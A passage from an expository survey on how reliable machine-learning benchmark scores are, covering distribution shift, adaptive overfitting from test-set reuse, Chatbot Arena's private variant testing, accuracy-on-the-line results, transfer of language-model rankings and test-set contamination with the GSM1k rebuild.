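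The age of the training articles explains little of this drop. Adding news from 2020 to the training data raised the score on the worldwide articles from 83.3 to 84.6, while adding articles from the regions themselves raised it to 90.1 and lowered the CoNLL-2003 score by only half a point. The larger gain didn't come mainly from having more text. On Asian news, adding Asian articles to CoNLL-2003 gave a score of 90.4, while adding more than twice as much text from the other four regions gave 88.5.

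The regional effect is probably smaller than nine points, because the two datasets also differ in how they label names. CoNLL-2003 labels "US$" as a name but mostly not the yen or the zloty, while the new dataset labels currencies from everywhere. A tagger that has learned the old convention loses points for following it on the new dataset, and Shan and colleagues found hundreds of such cases. They followed the guidelines of existing datasets but reduced nine categories to four for the comparison. Mixing old articles into the labelling, as Liu and Ritter did, would have shown how much these differences mattered.

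### Fresh tables, edited passages and real users

More recent work tests language models trained on much broader data. *FreshTab* (Onderková, Plátek and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt a benchmark in which a model writes short factual statements about a Wikipedia table. One new set has 100 tables from pages that were created between February and May 2025 or covered events from those months. It matches the old benchmark's mix of subjects, which was 73% sport. A second set of 200 tables has equal shares of sport, politics, culture and other subjects.

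With the mix of subjects matched, an automatic checker called TAPEX gave six open models slightly lower scores on most comparisons, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Across four models and 50 tables from each set, human raters marked 539 errors in statements about the old benchmark's tables, but only 444 for the matched set and 480 for the balanced one. Onderková and colleagues found that models often made simpler statements about the new tables. Simpler statements are easier to get right, so the lower error counts don't show that the models understood the new tables better. TAPEX's scores correlated at only 0.11 with the human ratings, so their small drop is weak evidence that the models did worse. The change of subjects had a clearer effect than the change of date, since models had lower TAPEX scores and more marked errors on the balanced set than on the matched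 one.

The mix of examples can matter even more when a system has to detect something rare. *HateDay* (2024) compares standard hate-speech datasets with 240,000 labelled tweets chosen to represent a single day on Twitter, in eight languages and four countries. It reports that the standard datasets greatly overestimate how well detectors work on real posts, especially in non-European languages. This is partly because the standard datasets have a different balance of hateful and harmless posts. Suppose a detector catches 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If half the posts in a test set are hateful, 94% of the posts it flags are hateful and its F1 is 86. If only 1% are hateful, those figures fall to 14% and 24, although the detector's error rate on each kind of post is the same. Detectors also had trouble distinguishing hateful posts from merely offensive ones, which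 a change in the balance wouldn't cause.

In *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) replaced the passages in six question-answering benchmarks, including SQuAD, with other versions from Wikipedia's edit history that still contained the answer. They tested eight small open models whose training text is public, so they could measure how similar each passage was to the version the model had read, on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy generally fell as similarity decreased. For each 0.1 drop in similarity, it fell by an average of about 8 points on SQuAD 2.0, a later version of SQuAD with some unanswerable questions, and about 2.4 points on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several passages. People's accuracy showed no consistent decline.

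The study's most dramatic figure comes from BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, where one 7-billion-parameter model fell from 71.1% on the most similar passages to 12.5% on the least similar, far below chance. A filter can push scores that low, as with the image benchmarks that Asadi and colleagues cleaned. Wu and colleagues had removed every question that a model could answer correctly without the passage, so a model that ignores the passage scores close to zero. The fall shows that the model made less use of unfamiliar passages, but 12.5% is not an estimate of its accuracy on ordinary questions. Each level of similarity also contains different passages, and some may be harder for models in ways that people don't notice.

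Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied requests that people sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. They trained three open models on requests from one period, group of users or place, then tested them on requests from another. GPT-4o compared each model's responses with those of a copy trained on requests from the same source as the test, and chose the better one. The mismatched model lost 73% of these comparisons on average, and 88% when the requests came from a different group of users. These percentages measure GPT-4o's preferences, not drops in accuracy. Two equally good models would each lose about half the time, and a judge can prefer one response even if both are useful. The results show that training on matching requests helped consistently, but not how many more requests the mismatched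 models would have failed.

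## Did years of reuse make the test sets misleading?

Researchers have tested models on the same CIFAR-10, ImageNet and CoNLL-2003 examples for years, keeping the ideas that scored well. If a change raises the score from 91.2% to 91.4%, the new model may be better, or it may just happen to suit those examples. Over many such choices, the lucky gains can add up and make the score overstate accuracy even on new examples from the same source. This is called adaptive overfitting, and it causes the adaptivity gap in the three-part sum.

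### Models fixed in advance

Testing a lot of models is fairly safe if the developer fixes all of them before seeing any test scores. For one model and *n* test examples, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the test accuracy is off by more than ε to 2exp(−2ε²*n*). For *k* models, the chance that at least one is off by that much is at most *k* times as large, a step known as the union bound. Setting the total to 5% and solving for ε gives

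ε = √( ln(2*k* / 0.05) / (2*n*) )

With 10,000 examples, the margin is 1.4 points for one model, 2.0 for a hundred and 3.0 for a million. (The margin for one model is wider than the 0.6 points given earlier for a 90% score because Hoeffding's inequality holds for any accuracy and doesn't assume a bell curve.) The margin grows slowly because it depends only on the logarithm of the number of models, so picking the best of a million fixed models would probably overstate its accuracy by no more than 3 points.

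### How to score 61% by guessing

The bound fails once the choice of a model depends on earlier scores. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) demonstrates this with a competition that has 12,000 hidden yes/no labels, 4,000 of which determine the public score. An attacker submits lists of random answers, keeps those that score at least 50%, and submits the majority vote of the kept lists.

Suppose the attacker starts with 1,000 random lists. About 500 survive, and by luck they are right on about 50.6% of the 4,000 public labels on average. The majority vote combines these small advantages and, by a rough calculation, gets about 61% of the public labels right. It still gets only about 50% of the other 8,000 right, because the attacker learned nothing about them from the scores.

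For 1,001 models fixed in advance, the formula gives a margin of 3.6 points on 4,000 examples, but the last submission is off by 11 points. The attacker could have kept or discarded the lists in 2^1000 different ways, each with its own majority vote, and the union bound has to cover all of them. For 2^1000 models the margin is 30 points, which is too wide to be useful. With *k* submissions, the error from this attack grows as √(*k*/*n*), much faster than the √(ln *k*/*n*) for *k* fixed models.

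Nobody develops real models this way, but Dwork and colleagues got a similar result from a procedure that looks like good practice. They generated 10,000 random attributes for each example and assigned the labels by coin flip, so no classifier could truly beat 50%. Their simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the training set, and kept only those whose correlation in the holdout set had the same sign and was large enough. A classifier built from 500 of these attributes scored over 63% on the holdout set of 10,000 examples. The analyst had used the same holdout set to select the attributes and to test the classifier.

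### Two ways to protect a test set

Researchers could avoid the problem by committing to every analysis in advance, but Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, considers this too restrictive for most modern work. The alternative is to limit how much the analyst learns from each test.

Dwork and colleagues do this with an algorithm called Thresholdout, which gives the analyst only indirect access to the holdout set. When the analyst submits a model, the algorithm compares its accuracy on the training and holdout sets. If the two are close, it returns the training accuracy, so the analyst learns only that they are close. If they differ by more than a threshold, which is itself noisy, it returns the holdout accuracy with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. The method relies on differential privacy, a guarantee that no single example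 has much influence on the answers. The number of questions it can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number of times the analyst overfits grows more slowly than the square of that size.

In the experiment with random attributes, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% accuracy. When 20 of the attributes carried information about the label, the analyst still found a good classifier. But the threshold was 4 points, and the reported accuracy could be wrong by about that much, which is often more than the difference between rival models on a mature benchmark.

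Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for leaderboards, which only need an accurate score for the best model so far. The Ladder publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. With a margin of one point, the best score can improve at most about 100 times, however many models people submit. The union bound therefore has to cover far fewer possible sequences of published scores.

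The Ladder's formal guarantee is loose, allowing an error of about 16 points for 1,000 submissions and 10,000 examples. It did much better in practice. Under the majority-vote attack, a version that sets its own margin showed no more bias than expected from luck among the random lists. Blum and Hardt also applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a photo-quality competition on Kaggle, a machine-learning contest platform. The ranking hardly changed, and the few swaps in the top ten involved differences too small to be statistically significant.

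Someone with several accounts can get around a Ladder that tracks each participant separately. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

### Looking for the damage

The re-collected image and text benchmarks showed no clear sign of the diminishing returns that serious adaptive overfitting would produce. But all of these comparisons except the reshuffling tests used newly collected examples, so differences in distribution between the old and new examples could have hidden some of the overfitting.

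Kaggle competitions largely avoid that difficulty. The organisers usually split the test examples at random into public and private parts. Participants submit predictions for all of them without knowing which are which, and see only their public scores until the competition ends. The private part is therefore close to the hidden test set that Recht and colleagues wanted for ImageNet. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

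They looked most closely at the 34 competitions scored by accuracy. In all but one, a line fitted to the public and private scores ran close to the diagonal, where the two are equal. The exception was a contest on recognising surfaces from robot data, and its organisers confirmed that the split was not properly random. Comparing the fitted line with the diagonal would also have revealed inflation shared by every submission, which the slope alone doesn't show.

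Overfitting should be worst among the submissions with the highest public scores, so Roelofs and colleagues examined the top 10% separately. In two of the four largest competitions, public and private scores still agreed closely. In a contest on predicting insurance purchases, the public scores were about a point higher than the private scores, and in one on speech recognition they were about a point lower. The speech contest had 24,263 submissions and only 3,171 public test examples, so participants had plenty of opportunity to overfit.

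Two more competitions showed large differences among the top submissions. One used brain recordings from only seven people, and the other had just 90 public test examples. Other outliers also had very small test sets or non-random splits.

The last check found some evidence of adaptive overfitting. For each submission, Roelofs and colleagues calculated how often a random division of the test set would produce a gap as large as the real one. In most of the four largest competitions, large gaps were more common than expected by chance. They were most common among the top 10% of submissions and least common among teams' first attempts, as would be expected from adaptive overfitting. But a chance division of the test set affects similar models in similar ways, so their gaps aren't independent evidence. The insurance contest also had almost 200,000 test examples, enough to make even a tiny gap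 statistically significant. Where there was overfitting, it typically amounted to less than one percentage point of accuracy.

Kaggle is a somewhat favourable case because it limits how often teams can submit, and teams know that the private score decides the winner, so they have a reason not to chase the public one. Researchers who publish on ImageNet face neither constraint. The MNIST test set was reused for longer, and after 25 years accuracy was at most 0.4 points lower on the rediscovered digits than on the original test set.

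Small differences in scores can still change who wins. Roelofs and colleagues didn't study rankings, because luck alone can reorder teams with nearly equal scores. Tuning can also go wrong more often on small datasets. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined automatic searches for a model's best settings and found some overtuning, its term for tuning that hurts performance on new data, in about 40% of them.

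### Why has reuse done so little harm?

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) attributes the robustness to models making many of the same mistakes. If two models each score 90% and their errors are unrelated, exactly one of them is right on 18% of examples. With 10,000 test examples, the difference between their scores then has a standard deviation of about 0.42 points. If exactly one is right on only 4% of examples, the standard deviation is 0.20 points, so luck is less likely to put one model well ahead of the other. There is some evidence for such similarity, since Recht and colleagues found that neural networks shared many errors on CIFAR-10, and Blum and Hardt suspect the same of the best entries in the photo contest.

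Having many classes may also limit overfitting from test-set reuse. With two classes, knowing that an answer is wrong reveals the right one, but with ImageNet's 1,000 classes it leaves 999 possibilities. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt showed in 2019 that overfitting through reuse is harder when there are many classes, and *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* reports results consistent with this. The number of classes can't be the whole explanation, because Kaggle's "Dogs vs. Cats" contest has only two and wasn't an outlier.

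Researchers may also have less choice than the number of possible networks suggests. Recht and colleagues note that researchers usually apply similar training methods to the same training data and discard models that fit that data badly. So few models may reach the test set that something like the bound for fixed models still holds. Blum and Hardt say that researchers who pay attention only to clear improvements over the previous best are in effect following the Ladder. Recht and colleagues found little evidence in their experiments for either explanation.

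Test-set reuse may still have inflated the scores of all ImageNet models. Most recent networks reuse design choices that earlier researchers made by looking at the same images. If some of those choices suit the test images in particular, every later model could share the advantage. The Kaggle and MNIST results suggest that this effect would be small, but neither measured it on ImageNet.

### Publishing the best of 27 scores

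Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard for language models, doesn't have a fixed test set. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. LMArena, which runs the site, turns the votes into scores using the Bradley-Terry model, in which each model has a strength π and

P(*i* beats *j*) = π*ᵢ* / (π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*)

A lead of 100 points on the Arena's scale means winning about 64% of votes, and a lead of 10 points means winning about 51%.

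New prompts make it harder to tune a model to particular questions, but a company can still test several versions and publish only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found extensive private testing by a few companies, including 27 variants tested by Meta shortly before it released Llama 4 and 10 by Google between January and March 2025.

Luck alone would modestly raise the best of these scores. Suppose that 27 variants are equally good and each score has a standard error of 10 points. The highest of 27 draws from a bell curve is on average about two standard deviations above the mean, so the best score would be about 20 points too high. As with models fixed in advance, this error grows slowly as variants are added, reaching about 22 points with 50.

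Singh and colleagues give two figures for the boost in their simulation, about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. The two figures can't describe the same simulation, because more variants should produce a larger boost. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the 100-point figure came from bell curves with an arbitrarily chosen spread. Its own simulation, based on real Arena data, found a boost of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That is a more believable estimate of the boost from luck, though both sides have an interest in the answer. Most of the *Leaderboard Illusion* team worked at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard.

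Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied, correctly, that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is noise. But a company that can publish the higher of two scores benefits from that noise. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

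Some of that second difference may be real. *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena's technical reply, argues that the simulation confuses lucky scores with real differences between variants, and that helping companies find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. But the variant that Arena voters prefer may not be the best for other uses. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate against a Llama model on 500 Arena-style prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, went from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena points out that an AI judge, not Arena voters, decided those wins. MMLU is also very different from chatting, so the MMLU scores don't show whether the model improved at conversation outside the Arena.

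The Llama 4 model on the leaderboard was a version customised for human preference. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, LMArena said that it was adding the publicly downloadable version to the Arena and that Meta should have made the customisation clearer.

LMArena first responded to *The Leaderboard Illusion* by saying that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. Willison objected that the company can choose which model to release after seeing all the scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* recommends that LMArena publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit how many variants a company can test at once, perhaps to three.

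If a company had tested more than 10 models in parallel, LMArena instead planned to label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes. New votes reduce the effect of luck, but if the site pools them with the old ones, an 11-point boost from the first 3,000 votes would still be about 5.5 points after another 3,000. Using only votes cast after the company chose which model to release would remove the boost.

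## Can a model's score on new data be predicted from its old score?

Every model that Recht and colleagues ran on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets lost accuracy, but the old scores closely predicted the new ones. When the new scores are plotted against the old, the models fall near a straight line. Where such a line exists, developers can still use the old test to choose between models, even if every score on it is too high.

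### A straight line on the probit scale

A straight line fitted to plain percentages can't hold for all scores, because accuracy can't go below 0% or above 100%. The line fitted to CIFAR-10 would predict a new score of minus 5% for a model with an old score of 40%. Recht and colleagues got a better fit on the probit scale, which has no such limits.

The probit scale uses the standard normal curve, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Φ(*x*) is the share of the area under the curve that lies to the left of *x*. The probit of an accuracy, written Φ⁻¹, is the *x* with that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2, so a rise from 84% to 98% is about as large on this scale as a rise from 50% to 84%.

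The drops for strong and weak models are much closer in probits than in percentage points. The best CIFAR-10 model lost 2.9 percentage points and the worst lost 15.4, but their probits fell by 0.45 and 0.50. On ImageNet, AlexNet's probit fell by 0.31, and the probit of the best model, PNASNet, fell by 0.36. On this scale, the better models were not clearly more robust.

### A model of skill and difficulty

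Recht and colleagues show how such a line could arise. They assume that every image has a difficulty *t*, every classifier has a skill *s*, and the classifier gets the image right with probability Φ(*s* − *t*). They also assume that the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean *m* and variance *v*.

By the definition of Φ, the probability of a right answer is the chance that a standard normal variable *Z* is at most *s* − *t*, or equivalently that *Z* + *t* is at most *s*. The sum of two independent normal variables is also normal, so *Z* + *t* has mean *m* and variance *v* + 1. Averaged over the test set, the accuracy is

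A = Φ( (*s* − *m*) / √(*v* + 1) )

If *v* = 1 and the mean difficulty rises from 0 to 0.5, the accuracy of a classifier with skill 1.5 falls from Φ(1.5/√2), about 86%, to Φ(1/√2), about 76%. The accuracy of a classifier with skill 0.5 falls from about 64% to 50%. The weaker classifier loses more percentage points, but both lose the same amount on the probit scale, about 0.35.

The two classifiers are 22 points apart on the old test and 26 on the new one, so each additional point on the old test corresponds to about 1.2 points on the new one. Harder images alone can therefore produce a slope above 1 in plain percentages, like the slopes on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

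For two test sets with means *m*₁ and *m*₂ and variances *v*₁ and *v*₂, eliminating *s* gives

Φ⁻¹(new) = *a* × Φ⁻¹(old) + *b*

with *a* = √(*v*₁ + 1) / √(*v*₂ + 1) and *b* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂) / √(*v*₂ + 1). Every classifier has the same *a* and *b*, so all of them lie on one line.

The derivation depends on describing each classifier's skill with a single number, which implies that the same images are hard for all classifiers. This is roughly true of networks that share many errors, but not when some use a cue that others don't. In the example of ink on skin photographs, the best model on the archive was therefore not the best at the clinic.

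### Thousands of models

Two large studies tested how often a model's old accuracy predicts its accuracy on new data. In one of them, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) ran 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. Accuracy on the original ImageNet test set predicted accuracy well on ImageNetV2, on photographs of household objects in unusual positions, and on video frames.

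In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and ran over 100,000 evaluations, which went well beyond rebuilt benchmarks. The table gives R², the share of the variation in new scores explained by a line on the probit scale.

| Old data | New data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, another rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
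| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10, the same line related old and new scores for modern networks and for old methods such as nearest neighbours. Training for longer, or on more images from the same source, changed both scores but kept the model on that line.

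Miller and colleagues also derive a line without assuming that images have difficulties. In their theory, each of two classes is a round cloud of points in a space with many dimensions, and a flat boundary separates them. The new data scales the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and also moves their centres in a random direction. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly parallel to the boundary, so that movement hardly affects accuracy. What remains is

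Φ⁻¹(new) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(old)

If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, a classifier that scored 90% on the old data gets about 82% on the new.

The theory also predicts that scores should stop following the line if the new data changes the shape of the clouds as well as their size, because that change affects different classifiers differently. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images. The line fit with an R² of only 0.44 when the noise was spread equally in all directions, and 0.93 when the noise had the same pattern of variation as the images. Real photographs are far more complicated than the theory's two clouds, but these results matched its prediction.

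### Models above the line

The line makes it possible to separate robustness from ordinary accuracy. Taori and colleagues imagine one model that goes from 80% to 75% on new data and another that goes from 90% to 76%. The first loses fewer points, but the second is better on both tests. They therefore define effective robustness as

ρ = new accuracy − β(old accuracy)

where β is the new accuracy that the line for standard models predicts. A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero.

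Few of their 204 models had much more than that on rebuilt or independently collected test sets. Most of the exceptions were trained on far more data. The most accurate of them, EfficientNet-L2, lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, where the line predicted a loss of 8.6. More data wasn't always enough, since a network trained on 300 million images was slightly below the line. Training on as little as a thirty-second of ImageNet lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged.

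A model can also score above the line without being an improvement. Networks trained to resist deliberately altered images were on average 6.7 points above the line on a test of near-identical video frames, but the ResNet-50 versions were 8.5 points less accurate on that test than the ordinary networks they were derived from.

The first large gains came with CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned from 400 million web images and the text that accompanied them. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that CLIP models lose about 6 points on ImageNetV2, compared with 12 for most ImageNet models. CLIP differs from those models in several ways, so Fang and colleagues tested each difference separately.

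Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training photographs and trained a CLIP model on those pairs. Its scores fell roughly on the same line as those of ordinary ImageNet models, so learning from text did not by itself add robustness. They also took 15 million captioned Flickr images and trained a network on the images alone, using class names found in the captions as labels. This network did about as well as CLIP-style training on the same images. They conclude that more diverse training images were the main cause of CLIP's robustness.

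Their experiments give strong evidence that captions are not the source of CLIP's robustness. The evidence that the source is the diversity of the training images is weaker, because switching from one image collection to another changes many properties at once. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still describes the source of CLIP's robustness as an open question.

Some of CLIP's gain may come from not training on data from the same source as the old test set. Miller and colleagues applied networks trained on ImageNet to CIFAR-10's classes without any training on CIFAR-10. These networks still scored lower on the new test set than on the old one, but the drop was smaller than for models trained on CIFAR-10. Part of the usual drop thus seems to come from training on the old source, which raises scores more on the old test set than on the new one.

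Effective robustness also depends on how the line is drawn. On ImageNetV2, the 2025 image model DINOv3 scored 3.5 points above the straight line drawn in plain percentages. It scored only 2 points above a probit line, though that line is a crude baseline drawn through just two models, AlexNet and PNASNet.

### Where the line disappears or slopes downwards

Miller and colleagues found no usable linear relationship between old and new scores on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images in which models look for breast cancer. The new images came from a hospital that wasn't in the training data and that stained and scanned tissue differently. Models that scored 95% on images from the original hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new ones. Averaging each kind of model over ten training runs didn't remove the spread. The old score is nearly useless here, even for choosing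 a model. This is the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found that models with higher accuracy on Camelyon17's old hospitals can have lower accuracy on its new one. They took ten networks that differed only in their random seed and retrained the last layer of each many times, for between one and ten passes through the data. Within nearly every network, the versions that did better on the old hospitals tended to do worse on the new one. The differences in old accuracy were small, so they also used a training method that pushes models to rely on different features. Across this wider range of models, accuracy at the new hospital first rose with the old score and then fell.

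Teney and colleagues also found reversed relationships, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets using only standard methods, so the pattern is not limited to models trained to be different from each other, which might never be deployed. They argue that earlier studies missed the pattern by pooling networks and looking only at the end of training. When they pooled their own results the same way, the downward slopes merged into a vertical band.

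Wrong labels can also produce a downward slope. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), models trained on satellite images with a misleading cue and some wrong labels scored lower on new data the higher their old scores were. The slope was upward, as usual, when the labels were correct or when training stopped before the models had fitted the wrong ones.

Models with higher scores on the old test set can also score higher on the new one overall but lower on part of it. In an invented example, a cue misleads models on a tenth of the new images. Model A gets 80% of the ordinary images and 60% of the misleading ones right, while model B gets 90% and 30%. Model B scores higher overall, 84% to 78%, even though it is only half as accurate on the misleading images.

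*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a method called OODSelect to search for such groups in widely used benchmarks, and found coherent subsets where the upward line no longer holds. A search through enough subsets will turn up some odd ones by chance or by picking out hard images. To guard against picking out hard images, the researchers separated out the examples that models most often got wrong, according to MIT IMES's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*. A related paper, *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argues that many benchmarks show the line because their new data contains no harmful change in the cues. If so, upward lines are common partly because of which datasets researchers chose to build.

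### Do the rankings of language models carry over?

Research on language models mostly addresses the harder question of whether rankings on one benchmark hold on a different one. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested 61 models on 24 benchmarks. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average was 0.52, which means that two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of pairs, ignoring ties. Agreement between two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, was only slightly higher, at 0.55.

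Zhang and colleagues suspected that some models had received more training on certain tasks, so they fine-tuned every model on the same training examples for each benchmark and tested again. The average τ rose to 0.76, or agreement on about 88% of pairs, and for the two mathematics benchmarks it rose to 0.84.

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, got a similar result with a different kind of practice. They trained each model on one labelled example, then on the test questions without their answers, rewarding answers that matched the model's most common one. This brought the models' rankings on GSM8K and MathQA much closer together. The rankings on GSM8K and GSM-plus-mini, which has a similar format, already agreed before this training.

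These results are most useful to someone who plans to fine-tune a model anyway, because rankings of models as released transfer poorly. Rankings also agree more easily when models differ greatly in size, and the 61 models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, warns that a general ability extracted from benchmark scores is often a proxy for model size. Neither ranking study shows how well the order holds among the largest commercial models, which are much closer in ability.

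Models with similar scores can swap places even within a single benchmark. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) rescored models on half the questions in each of five benchmarks. They chose the questions that least favoured any family of models, such as Llama or Qwen, after allowing for ability. The overall rankings barely changed, with τ between 0.90 and 0.95. But among pairs of models from different families that had scored within one point of each other, 31% to 47% swapped places on four of the benchmarks. With random halves of the same length and similar make-up, typically only 11% to 25% did. On the fifth benchmark, WinoGrande, about a third swapped places with either kind of half.

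Those halves were chosen to remove differences between families, some of which may be real differences in ability, so a routine re-collection might reorder fewer pairs. But smaller changes, such as reordering the options on multiple-choice tests, moved models by up to eight places in *When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024). *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) reports that a different mix of subjects can change which model comes first even when most of the ranking stays the same.

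### Choosing a model and forecasting its errors

An old score is often good enough for choosing between models. It works best when the models were trained in similar ways, their scores are far apart, and the new inputs resemble the old ones. A test on the new inputs is needed when the lead is less than a point, when a CLIP-style model is compared with one trained only on the benchmark's own data, or when a cue might mean something different in the new inputs, as it can between hospitals.

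Forecasting an error rate, however, requires testing some models on the new data first to find the line that relates old scores to new ones. Recht and colleagues found a good linear fit on all three of their new ImageNet test sets, but the lines differed, and ResNet-152's scores on the three sets were up to 13 points apart. There is also no standard amount to subtract from an old score. *Position* (2025), a paper calling for a theory of capability behind AI evaluations, compares seven small language models' scores on original benchmark questions with their accuracy across natural rewordings. The original scores were too high for some combinations of model and task and too low for others.

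Testing on a modest sample from the new source removes much of this uncertainty. If a model gets 76% of 500 randomly chosen new examples right, the margin of error is about 3.7 points either way, much less than ResNet-152's 13-point spread. If a developer tests a range of models on that sample and their new scores fall close to a line when plotted against their old ones, the old score of another model trained in the same way gives a reasonable first estimate of its new score.

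## What changes when a language model may have seen the test?

Anyone can check which photographs are in ImageNet's training set, but for most language models, only the developer knows what the training data contained. That data usually includes a large part of the public web, where most benchmarks can also be found. If test questions, or close variants of them, end up in a model's training data, the benchmark is contaminated for that model and its test set is no longer held out.

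Like adaptive overfitting, contamination widens A(S) − A(D) in the three-part sum, but it can widen it far more. A model trained on the test questions and answers may memorise them all, whereas a developer who tunes a model against the test set learns only one score at a time.

### How test questions reach the training data

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four common ways that test questions get into training data. Web crawlers collect the benchmark's own files from code repositories. They also collect blog posts, teaching materials and worked solutions that repeat the questions. Developers fine-tune models on collections of questions and answers that include benchmark-like material. Finally, some developers deliberately add test questions to raise their scores, which is the only one of the four that involves intent to cheat. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should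 Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) adds that people copy benchmarks into new datasets, and that a model can absorb test content by training on another model's outputs.

Developers usually try to remove test questions from the training data by searching for text that matches the benchmark, such as a shared run of 13 words. This search misses paraphrases. A model may also have read enough related material to lead it to the right answer without ever seeing the exact question, as *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues.

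Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for semantic duplicates of test questions in the public training data of Olmo 3, a language model. They counted a training example as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test question. They searched all the data from the later stages of training and 1% of the pre-training data, and used a language model to judge the closest matches. Every problem in MBPP, a test of short Python programs, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the competition problems in CodeForces.

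One MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a function someone else had written to do the same thing. Programmers write such functions all the time, so this kind of overlap seems hard to avoid. The best standard filter removed only 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates, and all the filters together removed 10.9%. Together they removed 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates.

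Filtering can also miss exact copies. Olmo's developers had filtered their data, but Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles, word for word in one of the training datasets. The developers have since corrected the error.

### A new version of GSM8k

GSM8k is a collection of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, followed the example of the ImageNet experiment and had people write a new test set, GSM1k. Each writer saw three GSM8k problems and, without help from a language model, wrote a new one that took a given number of steps to solve.

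The writers produced 2,108 problems. A second person solved each one without seeing the answer, and the team discarded the problems on which the two answers differed, a third of the total. A further audit left 1,375. The remaining answers tended to be slightly larger than those in GSM8k, which can make problems harder for models, so the team dropped another 170 problems to match the two sets, leaving 1,205 in the final test.

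To check how closely GSM1k matches GSM8k, 19 people tried to pick the one GSM1k problem from groups that also included four GSM8k problems. They succeeded in 21.83% of 1,205 attempts, consistent with the 20% expected from guessing. Another 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 from GSM8k and 4.36 from GSM1k, so the new problems seem about as hard as the old ones or slightly easier. This comparison of difficulty is fairly weak evidence, because a test of 14 people solving about four problems each could easily miss a 10% difference. Discarding problems on which two people disagreed may also have made GSM1k easier, which would hide part of any drop in the models' scores.

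Zhang and colleagues tested 63 models with a standard prompt that included five solved problems from GSM8k's training set. They repeated the test with a prompt that used a different answer format and example problems from elsewhere. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with the standard prompt, and the drop with each prompt.

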